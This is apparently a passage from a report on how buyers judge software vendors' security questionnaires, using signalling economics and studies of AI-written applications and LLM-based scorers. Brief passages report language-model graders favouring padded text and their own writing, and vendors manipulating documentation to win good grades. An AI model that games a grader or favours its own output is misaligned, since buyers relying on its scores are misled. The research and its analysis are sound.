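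A buyer could apply this rule to a questionnaire with almost no effort. On the CAIQ, a vendor can answer "not applicable", which works much like silence, so a sceptical buyer would read an unexplained "not applicable" as a no.

The rule depends on conditions that vendor assurance often fails to meet. The buyer has to know that the vendor has the information. A vendor that has never commissioned a penetration test has no results to show, and a vendor with terrible results can pretend it never commissioned one. Milgrom notes that the buyer must also be able to detect withholding, which in practice means checking a statement such as "I have reported everything I know."

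Buyers also have limited time. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only *k* pieces of evidence, the seller presents the *k* most favourable. Suppose a vendor has ten comparable test results and the buyer will read three. If the vendor sends scores of 95, 92 and 90, the buyer should conclude only that the other seven are no higher than 90. A vendor that chooses which certificates and reports to attach can select the most favourable ones in the same way.

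The claim must also be easy to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which is too vague to verify. "We follow industry best practice" is similarly vague. "Our March penetration test left two serious flaws open" is much easier to verify, at least for a buyer who asks to see the test report.

Finally, the buyer has to be willing to act when a vendor doesn't disclose its results. Many buyers in ProcessUnity's survey who left repairs unfinished said they needed the vendor immediately. A buyer in that position can hardly threaten to go elsewhere, and a vendor that knows this has little reason to disclose bad results.

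### What a vendor loses if the claim is false

A buyer who cannot check a product's quality may still be able to see the consequences. Grossman's example is a car, whose construction is hard to judge but whose breakdowns are obvious. A warranty against breakdowns costs the maker of a bad car more than the maker of a good one, so it can substitute for evidence about how well the car is built.

A vendor could similarly promise to pay a customer $300,000 after any breach. If sound vendors have a 5% chance of a breach and weak ones 30%, the promise would cost a sound vendor $15,000 on average and a weak one $90,000. The weak vendor would again lose more than the $80,000 it stood to gain, so the buyer could tell the two apart as well as with the outside test, without reading anything about controls.

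Grossman goes further and argues that buyers should take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. That is too strong for software, where a sound vendor may have good reasons to offer less. Grossman assumes that customers do not affect the chance of a breakdown, but a bank can cause a breach by giving an assistant access to too many accounts. A start-up also cannot pay for a loss larger than its assets, so its full warranty would be worth little.

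A contract or law can also penalize the false statement itself, but this deters a vendor only if it expects the penalty to outweigh the gain from lying. Lost business is another penalty. Akerlof observes that a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, describes an earlier model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect future profits. Spence left reputation out because job applicants rarely enter the market. A vendor that answers hundreds of questionnaires a month has much more to lose, but only if customers discover a false answer and other buyers hear about it.

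Most lies are possible but have some drawback for the liar, who may face a penalty, spend effort on falsifying records or simply dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models these cases. In the model, almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver allows for it. Senders exaggerate less when the drawbacks are larger, but some of the best senders still make the same claim because it is the highest one available.

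Exaggeration is also a problem for honest vendors, because a buyer who expects inflated answers will mark down a truthful one. A vendor that admits a small gap may then look worse than it is. Kartik's result would help explain why so many vendors claimed perfect compliance in the 2020 RiskRecon survey, although it does not prove that they were exaggerating. Answers to a yes-or-no question bunch easily because yes is already the top of the scale. Asking how many days a vendor takes to fix a serious flaw leaves more room for answers to differ.

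### What different questionnaire items rely on

Most questionnaire items ask for a written explanation that takes effort, a fact the buyer can check, or a statement the vendor can be punished for if it is false. A buyer has a different reason to believe each one. A written explanation is credible if it is harder to write for a vendor that lacks the control, because that vendor has to invent a convincing account. The table sorts some typical items this way.

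| Item | What the vendor supplies | What the buyer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| How do you assess ways an attacker could manipulate your models? | A written description | Effortful prose |
| How would you respond to a breach? | A written plan | Effortful prose |
| What share of your laptops run detection software? | A figure and this month's coverage report | Checkable fact, if the buyer reads the report |
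| Has a risk assessment ever led you to change an AI feature? | The assessment and a record of the change | Checkable fact, though the vendor chooses the example |
| Do you have a SOC 2 Type 2 report? | The report | Checkable fact, if the buyer can trust the accountants |
| Will you tell us about a breach within 72 hours? | A clause in the contract | Punishable statement |
| Have you had a breach in the past three years? | Yes or no, with the answer written into the contract | Punishable statement, if a hidden breach is likely to come out |
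| Are audit policies reviewed annually? | Yes or no | Nothing, unless the buyer asks for more |

A buyer can often change what makes a vendor's answer believable. Suppose the buyer asks whether the vendor compares checksums once a year. If the vendor only has to say yes, it can do so without evidence or risk of penalty. If the buyer asks for the log of the last comparison, the buyer can check the answer, although a weak vendor might forge the log. If the contract makes the vendor liable for a false answer, the vendor has a reason not to lie.

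Written descriptions were probably a weak signal even before language models. Lee estimates that each questionnaire takes 5 to 15 hours, which is at most $1,500 of staff time at $100 an hour. A weak vendor in the example gains $80,000, so the labour of writing could not have kept weak vendors out. If written descriptions did help buyers tell strong vendors from weak ones, it was because weak vendors lacked the expertise to describe a control they didn't have, in enough detail to convince a specialist and without contradicting their other answers. A language model can now supply much of that expertise.

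## What happens to the signal when vendors use language models to answer?

Language models make a vendor's written answers less informative if they help weak vendors more than sound ones, and can make them more informative if the reverse is true. Economists have worked out when each of these happens and have studied AI's effect on job applications and business pitches. AI mostly made applicants harder to tell apart, though by varying amounts, and one group may have become easier to judge. These results apply only partly to vendors, because questionnaires consist mostly of factual questions.

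### Why it matters who gains more from AI

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model a sender who wants to look expert and a receiver who wants to know how expert the sender really is. The sender could be a job applicant and the receiver an employer who reads the cover letter. The quality of the letter is the signal, and it has four parts:

signal = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

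The boost is how much AI improves this applicant's letter, and it is zero when AI is unavailable. Noise covers chance factors, such as whether the applicant was having a good day. The employer sees only the overall quality of the letter, but knows whether applicants have access to AI and how much the boost tends to vary.

In the model, effort does not help the employer tell applicants apart. A given improvement in the letter raises every applicant's expected pay by the same amount, and effort is equally burdensome for everyone, so all applicants make the same effort and the employer allows for it. If AI improved every letter by the same amount, the employer could allow for that too. AI changes what the employer learns only if it helps some applicants more than others.

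The employer's average error, measured as the squared difference between estimated and true expertise, is:

average error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

Here ρ is the correlation between expertise and the signal. If ρ is 1, the employer can infer expertise from the letter with zero error. If ρ is 0, the employer can only guess the average.

The same formulas can describe vendors, with the strength of a vendor's security in place of expertise and a written answer in place of the letter. Suppose that security and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, security accounts for half the variance of the signal, so ρ² is 0.5 and the average error is 0.50. Now suppose that vendors get AI boosts with a variance of 0.25, and let *c* be the covariance between boost and security. Because security has a variance of 1, *c* is also the extra boost that comes, on average, with each extra unit of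 security. The squared correlation becomes:

ρ² = (1 + *c*)² ÷ (2.25 + 2*c*)

| Who gains more from AI | Covariance *c* | ρ² | Buyer's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Vendors with weaker security | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Neither group | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Vendors with stronger security | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

AI adds noise to the signal here and changes how much the signal rises with security. The noise arises because some vendors get a bigger boost for reasons unrelated to their security, such as a better tool. When *c* is −0.3, vendors with weaker security get more help, so an extra unit of security improves the answer by only 0.7 units instead of 1. When *c* is 0.3, an extra unit improves the answer by 1.3 units, which more than offsets the added noise. The break-even point is about 0.11, so a tool that favours sound vendors only slightly still leaves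 buyers worse off than no tool.

AI could also make a signal more informative if it helped weak senders so much more than strong ones that polished writing became a sign of weakness. Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely, and it cannot happen in the vendor example because the boost from AI varies too little.

Experts may gain more from AI than novices do. Cowgill and colleagues cite an informal test by Cleo Abram, a science presenter with no training in art, in which she and a professional artist she hired each made pictures with and without an image generator. About 3,000 people rated the pictures without knowing who had made them. AI improved both people's pictures, but it helped the artist more, because the artist knew which techniques to ask for. A security engineer might similarly know which details a specialist reader would look for, while a vendor without a security engineer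 would have to accept whatever draft sounded plausible.

### How buyers can learn as much at a higher cost

When AI makes imitation easier, high-ability senders can respond with a stronger signal. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies this response in a market where AI companies choose what their tools do and how much to charge. Senders have either high or low ability, and they can signal ability both with something AI can help produce, such as a written application, and with harder evidence, such as a supervised work trial. AI saves low-ability senders more effort than it saves high-ability ones.

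In an invented example, a weak vendor again gains $80,000 if buyers mistake it for a sound one. Each page of detailed, convincing evidence costs a weak vendor $800 to prepare and a sound vendor $200. A 100-page file would then cost a sound vendor $20,000 and a weak vendor $80,000, so the weak vendor would gain nothing by imitating a sound one.

Suppose AI cuts the cost per page to $100 for a weak vendor and $30 for a sound one, including the price of the tool. A weak vendor can now produce 100 pages for $10,000, so buyers stop trusting files of that length and trust only files of 800 pages, which again cost a weak vendor $80,000. A sound vendor pays $24,000. Buyers learn exactly as much as before, but the sound vendor spends more in total despite the much lower cost per page, and somebody has to read 800 pages.

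What a sound vendor pays in this example depends only on how its cost per page compares with a weak vendor's:

sound vendor's cost = $80,000 × (its cost per page ÷ a weak vendor's cost per page)

The ratio rose from 0.25 to 0.3. If AI had cut the costs to $100 and $40 instead, the ratio would be 0.4 and the file would cost a sound vendor $32,000. In the earlier market example, a sound vendor can afford only $30,000, so it would leave the market.

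AI companies may profit from making imitation easier. In one of Vaccari's worked cases, a company improves its tool for both high- and low-ability senders, so high-ability senders have to raise the quality of their work by 17% to stay ahead, and they buy more AI to do it. Receivers still identify everyone's ability correctly, but society is worse off than with the old tool because the extra signaling and the cost of improving the tool outweigh the savings.

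A subscription can stop high-ability senders from standing out. Suppose low-ability senders pay for one and can then add pages with almost no effort, while high-ability senders, who would save less by subscribing, still write by hand. Each extra page now takes a high-ability sender more effort than a low-ability one, so a slightly longer file is no longer evidence of high ability. If a file long enough to set high-ability senders apart would take more effort than it is worth, both groups may submit files of the same length.

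This outcome is less likely when AI companies compete. Vaccari finds that if at least two of them offer the same tool, there is an equilibrium in which they drop the membership fee and charge only the cost of computing, and receivers can identify high-ability senders again. Vendors can choose among several answering tools and general-purpose models, so the market for these tools is probably closer to competition than to monopoly.

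Vaccari shows that receivers can learn less when senders can provide more hard evidence. Verification capacity is the amount of hard evidence each sender can provide, such as the maximum length of a work trial. At a capacity of 1, hard evidence alone can distinguish the two groups. In the example, 95% of senders have high ability and a single company sells AI.

With a capacity of 0, high-ability senders need a lot of impressive writing to set themselves apart. The company earns most by selling to them, and receivers learn everyone's ability. With a capacity of 0.9, hard evidence mostly sets high-ability senders apart, so they have little use for AI. The company then earns more by pricing its tool for low-ability senders, who use it to match them. Receivers learn nothing about individual senders and can only assume that each has a 95% chance of high ability.

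Vaccari proves that a moderate increase in testing can backfire if it leaves written evidence to settle the remaining doubt. This is not a reason for buyers to verify less, because Vaccari chose parameters that produce the reversal and does not estimate how often it would happen. The reversal also requires a monopolist and an outside rule that raises the minimum capacity, since a receiver who foresaw the result would not choose the increase.

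Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) also find in *AI and the Market for Signals* that easier imitation can raise the standard for everyone. Workers in their model buy AI output and submit it as their own. In the equilibrium the paper studies, employers still learn each worker's ability, but the most able workers have to work harder than before unless AI is very cheap. If workers can also sell output on the side and AI is abundant, their signal stops depending on their own effort, and they tend to invest too little in skill. A vendor cannot resell its questionnaire answers, so the case without side sales is closer to vendor assurance.

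### What studies of pitches and job applications found

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments from spring and summer 2023 in which 343 people wrote job applications or start-up pitches. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to improve the text. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience read these texts, usually eight each, and estimated the chance that the writer had experience in the field. They knew which texts had involved ChatGPT.

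Readers rated the ChatGPT versions about 4% higher, and the variance of the ratings fell by about 9%. On average, readers estimated that 45% of the writers were experts, with or without ChatGPT, and the true share was about 50%. But ChatGPT made it harder for them to tell which writers were the experts. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that screening errors increased by 4–9%.

That range comes from the logarithm of the errors and from a measure of how unsure the readers were. The average squared error barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. ChatGPT seems to have made readers less sure rather than much more mistaken, which may explain why the measures differ. With ChatGPT, readers were confidently right less often (19% of the time instead of 22%), but they were also confidently wrong slightly less often (16% instead of 17%).

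The assessment also had little information to lose. Across all the texts, readers put the chance that the writer was an expert above 60% for 36% of the texts by experts and 32% of those by non-experts. A favourable judgement therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15. Answering 50% every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the readers' error. An assessment that started out more informative could have lost more.

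When the writer had used ChatGPT, readers said they would pay 6–9% more for other evidence (a background check on an applicant or market research on a start-up idea). The average amount rose from about $37 to $39.

The effect also depended on where the writers came from. ChatGPT helped non-experts more among writers from English-speaking countries (estimated covariance −0.034) and experts more among writers from other countries (+0.056). Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with limited English still knew the English terms of their trade, so they could guide ChatGPT better than non-experts.

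On the logarithmic measure, readers' errors rose by about 19% for writers from English-speaking countries and fell by about 16% for other writers. This is the best evidence that AI can make a signal more informative, but not conclusive, because readers' measured uncertainty did not differ clearly between the two groups.

The strongest evidence from a working market comes from *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which analysed about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted on the freelance platform Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score the proposals on nine criteria, five of which measured how closely the text addressed the job. A proposal that the applicant had copied almost unchanged from an earlier one got no credit on those five.

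Before ChatGPT appeared, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal that was one standard deviation better raised an applicant's chance of winning as much as bidding $26 less. Employers valued tailored text but not good writing in general. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job successfully.

By spring and summer 2024, the same improvement in a proposal was worth only about $15. Employers still paid more for better proposals, even though these no longer predicted which of the workers who won jobs would complete them successfully. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer to write scored worse, possibly because workers spent the time on drafts that needed repair.

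Unlike the ratings in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, the scores on Freelancer.com became more spread out after ChatGPT's release. The average rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, and the standard deviation rose from 3.0 to 4.6. In terms of Cowgill and colleagues' model, AI boosts had apparently added differences between proposals that had little to do with the workers' ability. Wide variation in the quality of proposals therefore doesn't guarantee that quality is informative about ability.

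Comparing two periods cannot separate the loss of the signal from other changes, such as in coders' productivity. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market from data before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5% because workers could compete only on price and visible facts such as their ratings.

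Those percentages apply to a complete loss of the signal, but employers on the real platform still valued a better proposal more than half as much as before. Employers in the simulation also did slightly better overall without the signal, because lower wages made up for less able workers. A lower price would help a bank less, because a breach at a weak vendor could cost it far more than the contract was worth.

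AI may also improve the parts of a document that readers care about least. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen group had access to ChatGPT 3.5 and a short guide to using it. Two of the company's recruiters graded each letter without knowing that some students had used ChatGPT.

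Letters from the ChatGPT group were 0.22 standard deviations better on average, but this was significant only at the 10% level. The gain was larger among the weakest letters, at 0.32 standard deviations for the tenth percentile. The overall gain came mainly from better introductions and closings. The section on the student's motivation, which had the strongest link to interview decisions, did not clearly improve, although about seven in ten students had asked ChatGPT for help with it. Recruiters were no more likely to favour interviewing students from the ChatGPT group, but with so few students the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

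The researchers then had 401 other recruiters grade a selection of the letters. Some of these recruiters knew only that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters, and they guessed correctly which ones 49% of the time, no better than chance. Others knew exactly which letters ChatGPT had helped with. They gave higher marks to the best unaided letters but did not mark down the rest. This preference rests on very little, since the selection included only four top-quality letters, two of them unaided. (ChatGPT, when asked to grade the students' letters, favoured the ones it had helped write.)

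Abbas Nejad and colleagues also used a model of hiring to estimate that the less informative letters reduced the value of matching workers with employers by at most 0.8%. As in the Freelancer.com simulation, AI changed who got which job more than it changed the total value of the matches.

### How far these results apply to vendors

On Freelancer.com, a little effort could separate good applicants from bad ones because each application was worth so little. Before ChatGPT, the average winning bid was $113 and the average job drew 29 applicants, so an application was worth less than $4 on average. Half the applications then took less than 42 seconds, so another minute of tailoring was a lot of extra work for that return. For a vendor, the staff time a questionnaire takes is trivial next to the value of a sale, so making answers easier to write does not by itself bring in weak vendors that used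 to stay out.

A lack of expertise was the more likely obstacle for weak vendors, and the experiments are more relevant here. A vendor describing a control it does not have is much like a person pitching in a field they have never worked in. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, readers rated experts' texts higher than non-experts' by 0.18 points on a five-point scale when the texts were written without ChatGPT, and by 0.13 points when they were written with it. That change is within the margin of error. A security specialist may also be harder to fool than someone reading short pitches for about $12 an hour, especially if the specialist can ask follow-up questions.

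The answers most at risk are therefore long descriptions, such as how a vendor assesses the ways an attacker could manipulate its models, rather than figures a buyer can check.

Answering yes or no takes no writing skill, so a language model cannot make these answers easier to imitate. But the model can change how often sound and weak vendors answer yes, depending on how accurate its drafts are.

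There is little evidence on how accurate answering tools are. Conveyor's figure of 80% is the share of drafts that reviewers left unedited. *RAG for Effective Supply Chain Security Questionnaire Automation* (Reza, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested QuestSecure, a tool that works much like the commercial ones, on security guidance and questionnaires from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The researchers measured how closely the drafts resembled reference answers and had another language model grade them.

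QuestSecure scored 4.5 for relevance but only 3.5 for faithfulness, which is roughly whether an answer sticks to its source documents. Two other versions scored 2.4 and 2.1 for faithfulness. All of them ran on models far behind today's, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. The gap between relevance and faithfulness could still matter, because a busy reviewer will spot an answer that misses the question more easily than one the documents don't support. Reza and colleagues did not compare any answers with a company's actual systems, so a draft could match its reference answer perfectly and still be false about the vendor that submits it.

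The earlier checksum example, with 50 sound vendors and 50 weak ones, shows how a tool could change the meaning of a yes. Suppose a tool catches most of the sound vendors' misreadings, so that 98% of them say yes instead of 90%. What buyers learn then depends on how the tool changes weak vendors' answers. (All the figures are invented.)

| What the tool does | Sound vendors that say yes | Weak vendors that say yes | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Chance a vendor is sound after a yes | Chance a vendor is sound after a no |
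|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Corrects sound vendors' mistakes only | 98% | 30% | 3.3 | 77% | 3% |
| Also drafts a yes for weak vendors from policies they do not follow | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 62% | 5% |
| Also stops weak vendors from saying yes without evidence | 98% | 20% | 4.9 | 83% | 2% |

A "no" becomes a stronger warning whenever vendors use the tool, because few sound vendors then answer "no" by mistake. A "yes" can become more or less informative. If the tool drafts false "yes" answers from policies that vendors have but don't use, a buyer who sees a "yes" can be only 62% sure that the vendor is sound, just below the 62.5% needed to keep sound vendors selling in the earlier market example.

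False yeses seem the more likely result for questions about routine procedures, because answering tools draw on written policies. The more vendors rely on these tools, the more a yes means only that a vendor has a document containing the right sentence. Such a yes would do little to distinguish weak vendors from strong ones, because a language model can write a set of policies as easily as it can answer questions about them. This is a prediction from how the tools work, and it could be wrong if vendors' staff check the draft answers carefully.

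A vendor could also set up its tool to prevent false yeses. Wolfia's product cites a document for each answer, which gives a reviewer something to check. A vendor's answers would be more reliable if it also required a record of the work, such as the log of the last checksum comparison, and answered no when there wasn't one. Sound vendors have a reason to do this, since they already have the records, but weak vendors that want the sale don't.

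Some vendors with good controls probably gain more from AI than weak vendors do. A small company may have nobody with the time or experience to describe its good controls, so its short, vague answers make it look weak. A company whose engineers write poor English has a similar problem. The results for writers from non-English-speaking countries suggest that AI could make such companies easier to recognise as sound. A buyer with many suppliers like these might then learn more from written answers than before, even if answers from large English-speaking vendors became less informative.

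AI may also change which vendors answer at all. The average job on Freelancer.com drew 63 applications after ChatGPT, up from 29 before, and employers considered a smaller share of them. In ProcessUnity's survey, respondents estimated that vendors never return 27% of questionnaires. If AI makes replying nearly effortless, buyers will hear from more of these vendors. That would help if sound vendors had been too busy to reply, but if weak vendors had been avoiding the questions, buyers would lose the warning they got from a missing reply.

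Vendors usually have more to lose from a false answer than freelancers do, because their contracts and reputations are worth more. Cowgill and colleagues leave later punishment out of their model and note that the threat of punishment might discourage faking. Their estimates could therefore overstate the harm among vendors that expect customers to discover false answers. The threat cannot deter a mistake the vendor has not noticed, such as a draft that repeats an outdated policy, but it can give the vendor a reason to check its drafts more carefully.

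The experiments also used much weaker AI than vendors have now. ChatGPT 3.5 could polish a letter but did little to improve a student's account of their motivation. A current model can research the buyer and search all of a vendor's documents before drafting an answer. Better models will presumably improve the answers of sound and weak vendors alike. They may also reduce the advantage of experts, who gained more in some of the earlier cases because they knew what to ask for. If a model needs little guidance, a weak vendor can get nearly the same draft as a sound one.

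To measure the effect on vendors, somebody would have to inspect the controls behind their answers. A large buyer could pick a random sample of vendors, ask each the same few questions, and then check the relevant systems and records. For each question, it would need the share of sound vendors and the share of weak vendors that said yes, calculated separately for those that used an answering tool and those that did not.

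## How well do language models score vendors' answers?

The better language models come close to experts when they judge whether a document meets a written requirement, and they make few mistakes when they compare a claim with a record. But they tend to favour longer answers and text that a model wrote, and different models often make the same mistakes. Even a perfect scorer of questionnaires would grade only what the vendor wrote, because it has no access to the vendor's systems. Few researchers have tested scorers on security questionnaires, so much of the evidence comes from legal documents, résumés, essays and code.

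### What Valid-AI-ted grades

In June 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched Valid-AI-ted, which uses a language model to grade cloud companies' answers to the CAIQ. The model scores each answer against the Alliance's guidance for implementing the relevant control. The vendor privately receives a score for every question and domain, along with suggestions for improvement. A vendor that passes can show a badge on its website and in the registry.

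At launch, members of the Cloud Security Alliance paid nothing and could resubmit as often as they liked, while other vendors paid $595 and could resubmit up to ten times. The Alliance's current programme page doesn't mention the fee or the limit. Google Cloud earned the first badge in August 2025, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). The scorer has also covered the AI-CAIQ since November 2025.

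The scorer grades a vendor's written answer without checking the control it describes. Suppose a vendor writes that an engineer compares the checksums of its saved models every quarter, and the answer names the tool and explains who investigates a mismatch. That answer deserves the same high score whether the engineer still makes the comparison or stopped a year ago.

The Cloud Security Alliance describes the badge as a sign that a self-assessment met its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". The scorer can judge completeness and clarity directly from the text, but has to infer the company's maturity from it. The launch announcement made a stronger claim, that the tool gives assurance of "a robust security baseline", and the Cloud Security Alliance repeated it in 2026. A grade for written answers could support that claim only if companies with poor security usually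 wrote worse answers, and the announcement contains no evidence that they do.

A vendor can also answer yes for a control that is incomplete. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows this when the gaps are minor and the vendor documents them and gives a plan and a date for fixing them. The rule is sensible for buyers who read the explanations, but a buyer who relies on the badge would miss the gaps.

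Neither the launch announcement nor the current programme pages give a pass mark, the number of badges awarded or any comparison between the tool's scores and experts' grades. Another certifier, HITRUST (2024), does publish a pass mark, requiring an average of at least 62 in every domain for its larger AI security assessment. The compliance software company RegScale (2025) advertised a Valid-AI-ted score of 97.7%, but without a pass mark a buyer cannot tell whether that is exceptional or ordinary.

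In *Valid-AI-ted*, the Alliance's chief executive, Reavis (2025), expected buyers to filter the registry by score and said that compliance software companies with the right licence would get the detailed scoring rubric. The long-term plan, still an aspiration when the tool launched, is to feed the scorer continuously updated system settings and audit logs. That would bring it much closer to grading the controls themselves.

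### How closely models agree with experts

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) is the closest test to a buyer's assessment. Fifty security professionals and five language models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, each rated the risk in simulated scenarios of questions and answers about security controls, on a scale from 0 to 10. The models consistently gave lower ratings than both senior and junior professionals.

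The professionals may have been too cautious, which can't be checked because simulated companies have no breaches to compare with the ratings. A consistent gap is also fairly easy to correct. Suppose professionals rate a typical weak vendor 7 and a typical sound one 4, while a model rates them 5 and 2. A bank that rejects vendors rated 6 or higher would catch the weak vendor with the professionals' ratings but miss it with the model's. Lowering the threshold to 4 for the model's ratings would catch it. A new threshold would help less if the model underrated weak vendors more than sound ones, because their scores would overlap more.

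In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. A small OpenAI model wrote the excerpts, with instructions on whether and how each system should violate one article of the European Union's AI Act. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt for the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

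The researchers used weighted kappa to measure how closely each model's ratings agreed with the experts' median rating. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. The models scored between 0.62 and 0.86. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts.

Some models were much too lenient. The weakest, o3 mini, gave a higher rating than the experts on 54% of excerpts and a lower one on only 2%. GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranked the excerpts about equally well, but GPT-4o's ratings were almost half a point too high on average, while GPT-5's were very slightly too low. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but did worse on the other three measures. Adjusting the threshold afterwards may therefore be safer than telling the model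 to grade more strictly.

The excerpts made the task easier because their writer was told to include a violation, so the evidence was usually somewhere in the text. A weak vendor has every reason to leave such evidence out. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get good grades, a risk for any scorer that reads text written by the company it is grading.

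Models small enough for an ordinary office computer do less well. Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, had eight of them check companies' policy documents against the 93 controls in ISO 27002, the companion standard to ISO 27001. The best result was a balanced accuracy of 75%, the average of the share of covered controls that the model recognised and the share of missing controls that it caught. If both shares were 75%, a verdict that the policy covers a control would have a likelihood ratio of 75 ÷ 25, or 3. Negi and colleagues state that their test does not measure whether companies put the controls into practice.

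Researchers have trouble doing better because companies keep their audit records confidential. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026), a paper on automated audits under a German government security standard, therefore uses an idealised example company called RecPlast.

### What scorers reward besides good controls

Language models tend to pick the longer of two texts when they compare them. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four language models compare pairs of summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons with a clear verdict, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. This doesn't prove that the models rewarded length itself, because a longer summary may contain more of the article.

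*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the two explanations. In one test, five models compared an answer with a padded version of it. Three clearly tended to prefer the padded version, and a Claude model slightly preferred the original. In another test, one answer was more complete than the other, and these four models chose the more complete one 88–100% of the time. Models can therefore recognise a thorough answer, but some also give credit for filler. A buyer can test its own scorer by padding a few old answers and checking whether their scores rise.

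Models may also favour their own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was widespread. When the same models evaluated the résumés, most preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

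The results were mixed when models wrote both versions. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own résumés to Llama 3.3's, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not consistently prefer their own work to another model's. If most vendors draft with AI, the most disadvantaged may therefore be the few whose engineers still write their own answers.

How much this costs a buyer depends on who those few are. Suppose that a scorer would pass 60% of sound vendors and 20% of weak ones if all of them wrote by hand, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose that AI-written answers are 40% more likely to pass. If every vendor uses AI, the pass rates rise to 84% and 28%, and the ratio is still 3. If all the weak vendors use AI but only half the sound ones do, 72% of sound vendors and 28% of weak ones pass, so the ratio falls to about 2.6. (These figures are invented, and a scorer that grades vendors one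 at a time may show less bias than one that compares two résumés.)

In the hiring experiment, two simple changes reduced the bias against human-written résumés by 17–63%. Xu and colleagues either told the models to ignore where a résumé came from, or combined a model's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing.

### Why a second model adds so little

A buyer who doubts one model's score might ask another model to check it. This helps only if the second model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that their mistakes often coincide. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random.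 Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because mistakes they shared with the key counted as correct. Similarly, if the model that drafts a questionnaire answer misunderstands the question, the model that grades it may make the same mistake and mark the answer correct.

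More recent models have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. All five graded texts that people had already graded, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. When a decision model called Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive versions of the language models also made these errors.

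Some of these errors may not be real. On scales with several levels, the models agreed with one another more than with the human grades, which could happen if the human graders followed unwritten conventions. Buyers would then still have a reason to write out their criteria in full.

The table shows what shared errors do to a second opinion. The first scorer passes 80% of sound vendors and 20% of weak ones, and a vendor must pass both. (The figures are invented.)

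| Second scorer | Sound vendors that pass | Weak vendors that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 64% | 4% | 16 |
| Passes 90% of whatever the first one passed | 72% | 18% | 4 |

In the last row, the buyer paid for a second scorer and learned nothing from it. The buyer would learn more from an analyst who asked to see the checksum log, because the log is new evidence.

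Shared errors could also shut a sound vendor out of many sales at once, because answers that confuse one buyer's model may well confuse the next buyer's too. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every employer had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared errors account for only part of the difference.

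### What automated scoring does better

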